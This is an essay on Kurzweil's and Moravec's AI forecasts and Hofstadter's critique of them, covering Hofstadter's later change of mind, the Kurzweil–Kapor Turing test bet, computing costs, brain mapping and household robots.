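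Even if fear led Kurzweil to his forecast, it could still be right. But the fear is a reason to check whether he chose convenient dates, and Moravec's dates are a useful comparison. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1995) expected robots to surpass people in mind and body in about fifty years, which would be about 2045, Kurzweil's own date. Moravec was content for robots to inherit the Earth, so he had less need of an early date. The comparison isn't perfect, since he also looked forward to uploading.

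If hope can distort Kurzweil's dates, it can also distort Hofstadter's estimate of "centuries", because Hofstadter had strong feelings of his own. He said he would have been "extremely upset" if researchers had come close to human intelligence in the past thirty years, because he would have feared that human minds were not deep. He admired people such as Chopin and Einstein, and hated the idea that a rigid machine could capture any of what they had. He called his own view the optimistic one because Kurzweil's seemed to him to make the mind shallow.

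Kurzweil also attributed his opponents' views to their psychology. In the replies that Alan reprints, he suggests that many arguments against thinking machines come from incredulity, and he compares his critics to the people who resisted Copernicus and Darwin. Neither man's account of the other's psychology helps anyone decide when a machine will think.

### Should anyone want it?

Hofstadter called Kurzweil's vision "repugnant". He thought that it looked idealistic but was selfish and greedy underneath, and that it would mean the end of human life. These are judgements about what is worth wanting, so no evidence about computers could refute them, and they are no reason to expect the future to turn out differently.

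Kurzweil denies that humanity would end. He expects civilisation to remain human, although he admits that people would have to broaden what they mean by "human". The superhuman machines would act as "transcendent servants" to those who chose to stay as they were, and looking after them would take only a trivial part of the machines' power. Some people would find this comforting, but others would feel like pets.

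Hofstadter's own philosophy makes his position harder to defend. If he thinks *Eugene Onegin* can survive in English, he needs a reason why humanity can't survive in silicon. His best answer would be that Kurzweil wants much more than a translation. Kurzweil expects that by the 2040s the artificial part of a person's intelligence will be billions of times more capable than the biological part, and a translator who made a poem a billion times longer would have written a different poem. But this is an argument against the enhancements, not against a faithful upload of someone who only wants to avoid death.

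The charge of selfishness is weaker. It may apply to a man who wants to live for ever, but not to the hope that nobody will have to die. Aaronson says that if pressing a button would free the world from loneliness, disease and death, he would hesitate for about five seconds before pressing it. Aaronson shares Kurzweil's values but rejects his predicted dates, while Hofstadter rejects both.

### Could readers separate the good ideas from the bad?

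Hofstadter said that the good and bad ideas were very hard to disentangle. Kurzweil separates some of them himself. *The Singularity Is Near* discusses computers that send their results back in time and the possibility that the speed of light has changed, but Kurzweil labels these ideas speculative and says that his forecasts don't depend on them. Still, they appear in the same chapter as his estimates of the brain's computing power and the date of the singularity, so it is easy to see why Hofstadter described the good and bad ideas as blended together.

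Aaronson managed to separate the ideas he accepted from those he rejected in a single blog post. He agreed with Kurzweil that suffering has little to recommend it, that there is nothing wrong with overcoming nature through technology, and that people would have to grant rights to machines that argued for them with originality and wit. He also thought uploading was compatible with the known laws of physics. He rejected the belief that current trends would continue almost without slowing. He thought progress in energy and transport had slowed, and that researchers would have to answer many easier questions before they could say how to build a human-level AI. If forced to guess, he would have said that building one would take many centuries or even millennia.

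The philosopher David Chalmers was more systematic. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), he set out the central argument as a few premises that a reader can accept or reject separately. They are that people will build AI as intelligent as themselves, that this AI will lead to something more intelligent than any human, and that this will lead to something as far beyond humans as humans are beyond mice. Chalmers took the argument seriously, but he needed only human-level AI to come within centuries, and he thought software was a bigger obstacle than hardware. The argument does not depend on Kurzweil's curves, nanobots or living for ever.

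In The New York Review of Books, Searle was willing to suppose, for the sake of argument, that computers would soon be more "intelligent" than people, but he thought Kurzweil's book went "over the edge" when it began describing downloading minds into them. Hofstadter and Aaronson, by contrast, had no objection in principle to downloading minds.

So readers could separate the ideas, but they didn't all reject the same ones. Aaronson, Chalmers and Searle were also unusually well prepared. Aaronson had programmed robots to play football and was an expert on quantum computing, so he could tell that Kurzweil's passages on it contained mistakes that didn't matter. Even expertise didn't always make readers doubt the forecasts, since Joy believed them despite knowing as much about computers as almost anyone who read the books.

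## What have later events, and Hofstadter's change of mind, done to the critique?

Two of Hofstadter's own forecasts had gone wrong well before 2007. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* he guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Hofstadter had also guessed that no program would compose like Chopin until it had lived in the world and felt what people feel. The composer David Cope then wrote EMI, a program that produced new pieces in the style of dead composers. Hofstadter had an audience at the Eastman School of Music listen to a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and many of the music faculty mistook EMI's for Chopin's.

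In May 2014 Hofstadter told about 20 engineers at Google, which had by then hired Kurzweil, that he was "terrified". His former student Melanie Mitchell attended the meeting and describes it in the prologue of her book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). Hofstadter told her that he was very sceptical of the singularity scenarios, but thought that "maybe their timescale is off, but maybe they're right". Several of the engineers expected human-level AI within 30 years and were not frightened by it. Hofstadter's deepest fear was that human-level AI would turn out to be easy, and that a few shallow tricks would account for Chopin's music.

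Mitchell has said that Hofstadter organised the symposia on intelligent machines because he already had this worry. He could call an idea crazy and still fear that it was true without contradicting himself, but readers of his 2007 remark would not have guessed how seriously he took the possibility.

### How he changed his mind

In public, Hofstadter continued to criticise AI programs. In 2018 he wrote that Google Translate lacked understanding, as Somers recalled in *The Case That A.I. Is Thinking* (*The New Yorker*, 2025). He also criticised GPT-2 and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text. In *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter* (*The Economist*, June 2022), he listed nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast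 and fruit. It also gave a date for Egypt's second trip across the Golden Gate Bridge. Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", because GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea, and he thought machine consciousness was at least decades away.

In *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor argued that GPT-3 could reject silly questions if the prompt told it to. If so, Hofstadter had tested GPT-3's default behavior and mistaken it for the limit of its ability. He had still found a weakness, since a person would object to the question about eggs without being told to.

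OpenAI released GPT-4 nine months after the essay. In Amy Jo Kim's 2023 podcast interview, *Doug Hofstadter*, Hofstadter said he used to think machines would take hundreds of years to come anywhere near the human mind, and had never imagined that one would overtake it. Now part of him thought it would happen in five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He described the collapse of "some of your most core beliefs" as traumatic, and said he thought about it every day.

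Hofstadter told Kim that in the 1960s he had written a program that produced random grammatical sentences, and had decided that its words meant nothing because they didn't track anything in the world. The new systems still made ridiculous mistakes, but most of the time their words did track the world, coherently and over long conversations, so he felt he had to grant that the words had meaning. He reasoned that meaning implied ideas, ideas implied thinking, and thinking implied some degree of consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down it the machines were.

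In July 2023, Hofstadter told the *New York Times* columnist David Brooks that ChatGPT was "scaring the daylights out of me". He said that two years earlier AI could not reliably find the essence of a situation, as people do when they hear an excuse and think of sour grapes, but that it now did so all the time. He had spent his career arguing that this ability is the core of intelligence, so he could hardly dismiss it in a machine.

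Hofstadter was no calmer two years later. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked him whether a singularity was approaching. Hofstadter called it "very possible" but gave no time frame. He recalled his essay from about 1993, "Who will be we, in 2493?", which addressed the question he later raised at Stanford. He had since changed the year in the title to 2093, and he now wondered whether to make it 2033.

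### What he took back and what he kept

Hofstadter has withdrawn his forecast of "centuries, at least". He also doubts an assumption behind it, that nothing much simpler than a human brain could match one. He told Kim that perhaps the mind was not as "impenetrably complex" as he had believed when he wrote his books. He came to this view because of the programs themselves, and did not credit Kurzweil's curves.

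Hofstadter still hates the prospect of machines taking over from humans, but he told Kim that it might be all right if it took hundreds of years. He compared humanity to a driver who enters thick fog and presses harder on the accelerator. In 2007 he had objected to the future Kurzweil's books described, and in 2023 he objected at least as much to the speed of the change.

He has also kept his view that a self needs a world. In July 2025, Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?* published Hofstadter's answer to a reader who believed that a chatbot had become conscious. Hofstadter replied that being an "I" is about "having experiences in the physical world", including joy, suffering and the fear of death. He found the chatbot's writing glib and saw no genuine thinking in it. He warned the reader about the ELIZA effect, named after a primitive chatbot of the 1960s. Mind Matters' *Computer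 scientist responds to claims that chatbots are conscious* recounts that some of ELIZA's users believed they were talking to an intelligent agent.

Four months later Somers quoted him saying that the models "do things that are very much like thinking", and that one could call it "a somewhat alien" kind of thinking. The two statements fit together better than they seem to, because in the letter he was judging a chatbot's prose about its own awakening, and to Somers he was describing what the systems can do in general. But in 2023 he had argued that thinking brings some consciousness with it. By 2025 he was willing to accept that the models think but much less willing to accept that they are conscious, and he hadn't explained where the earlier argument went wrong.

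Hofstadter has not revised his verdict on Kurzweil's and Moravec's books in any of these exchanges. He didn't mention Kurzweil to Kim or Horgan, and he referred to Moravec only to borrow his word "mindchildren". His change of mind makes Kurzweil's early date look much less crazy, but it has no bearing on uploading or living for ever.

### Human-level AI and the Turing test by 2029

Aaronson, another sceptic, also changed his mind. He had once guessed that human-level AI would take many centuries or even millennia. In September 2026, he wrote in *LLMs and self-referentiality* that AI now outperforms most people at most intellectual tasks that are well defined enough to judge. He added that the latest models can discuss Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of mathematical proof, better than most people can. By Aaronson's standard, Kurzweil's date of 2029 was slightly too late.

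The standard leaves out a lot, including almost everything people do with their hands. The paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether intelligence has a single scale. Without one, nobody can say that intelligence grows exponentially or passes a human level on a particular date. Kurzweil's forecast partly avoids this objection because he named a test.

In 2002 Kurzweil also made a bet with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, who wagered that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Kapor and Kurzweil (2002), in *Bet 1*, set the stake at $20,000, which goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to Kurzweil's foundation if Kurzweil does.

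Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, published the rules. Three judges each hold a two-hour typed conversation with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, which makes 24 hours of conversation. Everyone may lie about their life history. The computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human
- achieve a median rank for humanness at least as high as that of two of the three people, after each judge has ranked all four candidates.

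The ranking is harder to pass than it looks. If the judges could only guess which candidate was the machine, it would be equally likely to take any of the four places, and it would pass only somewhat more than half the time. A session includes at least three such trials, but Kurzweil and Kapor didn't specify how many the computer must pass, and that number could decide the bet.

The closest thing to a controlled result comes from a much shorter test, run in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego. Judges held two typed conversations at once, one with a person and one with a machine, and decided after five minutes which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young, internet-savvy person, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. They picked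 ELIZA 23 per cent of the time, slightly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o.

A score of 73 per cent means judges found the machine more convincing than the real people, so it passed the test as Jones and Bergen set it up. But the test isn't very demanding, since a program from the 1960s fooled almost a quarter of the judges. A two-hour test would give judges far more chances to catch a mistake. A modern system would also have to hide its breadth of knowledge and typing speed, which no human can match.

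Kurzweil had predicted that by 2019 there would be reports of machines passing the Turing test under loose conditions. Such reports came in 2014, about a chatbot called Eugene Goostman that posed as a teenage boy. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed and published his own conversation with it. He expected many more dubious claims before a machine really passed. In late 2025, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave him an 85 per cent chance of winning the bet, which runs until the end of 2029. They were answering a question about the bet itself, Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020).

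### The price of computing

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 20 million billion calculations a second by about 2020. That year Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3080 graphics card at $699, rated at about 30 trillion calculations a second. At that rate, $1,000 bought about 43 trillion, so Kurzweil's forecast was nearly 500 times too high. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which the same card does several times faster, but this closes only a small part of the gap. The full gap is about nine doublings, so the forecast was nine years early if the price of computation halves every year, or eighteen if it halves every two years.

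Moravec did better because he thought matching the brain would take much less computing. He estimated 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, and expected cheap machines of that power in the 2020s. In 2022 Nvidia released a $1,599 card rated at about 80 trillion calculations a second. That is close to his estimate, although an instruction and a calculation aren't exactly the same.

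Kurzweil's critics had mostly expected software, not hardware, to fall behind his predictions. Mitchell wasn't worried by his books because his arguments were about hardware, and she saw no sign that anyone's understanding of intelligence was growing exponentially. Instead, capable software arrived roughly on time even though cheap hardware was late. Companies made up for the late hardware by training their models on huge clusters of chips that no individual could afford. Kurzweil was therefore right that growth in computing would matter enormously, although the $1,000 computer he predicted had little to do with it.

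### Nanobots and uploading

Nobody has sent nanobots through a living person's brain to record its wiring. The nearest existing technology is much cruder. Neuralink's implant, first placed in a patient in January 2024, lets paralysed people control a computer by thought. It has 1,024 electrodes on threads that a surgical robot pushes into the brain, whereas Kurzweil's scan would have to cover 100 billion neurons.

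Uploading isn't predicted until the end of the 2030s, so the prediction hasn't failed yet. Researchers have made progress in mapping dead brains by slicing them and tracing the connections under a microscope. They published the first complete wiring diagram, of a worm with 302 neurons, in 1986, and that of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. The number of neurons in the largest complete map doubled about every four years over that period. A human brain has roughly 700,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so to map one by 2039, researchers would have to double the number about every nine months.

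The evidence on this forecast still favours Hofstadter. AI may speed up the work, as Kurzweil could argue, but even a complete map would not be an upload. Researchers would also need to know which details of a neuron matter, as Kurzweil himself says.

### Moravec's robots

In his Stanford talk, Moravec said he planned to begin in factories, where he expected transport vehicles to map their surroundings in three dimensions within five years. He thought sales of these vehicles would give the technology enough credibility for a home robot vacuum cleaner, and that more capable household robots would follow. He expected the whole development to take thirty or forty years.

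| What Moravec expected | His date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A robot vacuum that maps the house and empties itself at a dock | Before 2010 | Neato sold a mapping vacuum in 2010. iRobot added mapping in 2015 and a self-emptying dock in 2018 |
| A general-purpose robot at the level of a lizard | About 2010 | Nobody sold one for the home by then. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid |
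| A robot at the level of a mouse | About 2020 | Researchers had taught robots by reward and punishment, largely in simulation, but had no general-purpose household robot |
| A robot at the level of a monkey | About 2030 | Not yet due |
| A robot that reasons like a human | About 2040 | Not yet due, but AI without a body already reasons well |

Moravec was nearly right about the robot vacuum cleaner, but at least fifteen years early about the robot he expected to follow it. When 1X began taking orders for its humanoid, it still planned to have human operators guide the robot remotely through chores it hadn't learned.

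The order of events is a bigger problem for Moravec than the delay. He expected robots to follow the course of evolution, with movement and perception first and abstract reasoning last. In his talk he imagined a third-generation robot that could chat about its plans for the day but knew nothing about the world outside the house. In 2026 a chatbot can discuss almost anything about the outside world but can't tidy a room. Moravec should have been less surprised by this than most people, because he had observed in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to make them see and move like a one-year-old. But he wrongly concluded that they would have to master seeing and moving before they could reason.

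### Did theory have to come first?

Holland said at Stanford that researchers wouldn't get far without a much better theory of intelligence. Hofstadter similarly complained, in a profile excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), that very few people in AI were interested in how human intelligence works. Researchers without that interest have still made the kind of progress that Holland thought would require a better theory.

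Somers describes how, in the 1980s, a group of psychologists and computer scientists built small artificial neural networks, loosely modelled on the brain, and improved them by gradient descent, in which a computer repeatedly compares the network's guess with the right answer and slightly adjusts the strength of the network's connections to reduce the error. Many researchers thought such networks were too crude for real work. But as the networks grew, they began to solve problems that people had written dissertations on, such as reading handwritten digits. Language models are trained by the same method on a large part of the internet.

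Understanding has tended to come after a working machine. The neuroscientist Doris Tsao told Somers that machine learning had revealed more about the essence of intelligence than neuroscience had in a hundred years. Somers compares this to flight. The Wright brothers took some hints from birds, but people worked out exactly how birds fly only well after they had a working aeroplane. This is a problem for Kurzweil's plan as well as for Holland's objection, because Kurzweil expected engineers to find out how the brain works and then copy it.

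A defender of Holland can say that the missing theory did arrive, as a set of ideas about learning. Aaronson thinks events have vindicated the old ideas that intelligence is about prediction and prediction is about compression. The best way to store millions of sums in a small file is to store a calculator program instead, and writing one requires understanding arithmetic. Similarly, a network with limited space is better at predicting a vast amount of text if it captures the patterns behind the words. Somers reports that one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek is one six-hundredth the size of the text it learned from.

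The dates weaken this defence. Mathematicians had worked out the link between prediction and compression in the 1960s, and neural-network researchers were using gradient descent in the 1980s. If that was the theory AI needed, it already existed when Holland spoke in 2000, and researchers mainly lacked computing power and data. The best candidate for a later idea is the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that nearly all language models now use. It is an important piece of engineering, but it doesn't explain what intelligence is.

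Hofstadter's own theory has a mixed record. Many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, including Aaronson, concluded that self-reference was the secret of intelligence. Aaronson points out that nobody had to build self-reference into language models, which can talk about themselves because they can talk about everything else. Signals pass through the network in only one direction, which astonished Hofstadter, although each word a model produces becomes input for the next. Aaronson grants that a defender of Hofstadter could say a strange loop emerges during training, and that self-reference may still explain consciousness, but he rejects the idea that conversational intelligence depends on it.

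Hofstadter's other main idea, that thinking is seeing one thing as another, looks much better. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which work like coordinates, so that words with related meanings lie close together. Analogies can then be solved by arithmetic. Subtracting the numbers for "France" from those for "Paris" and adding those for "Italy" gives a point whose nearest word is "Rome". In 1988 the cognitive scientist Pentti Kanerva proposed that human memory works in a similar space, and Hofstadter wrote in a foreword to Kanerva's book that it gave him his first glimpse of how the whole brain might work. According to Somers, the Anthropic researcher Trenton Bricken has argued that the mathematics of the Transformer closely approximates Kanerva's model. If Bricken is right, Hofstadter recognised a good theory almost thirty years before engineers built the Transformer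 without using it.
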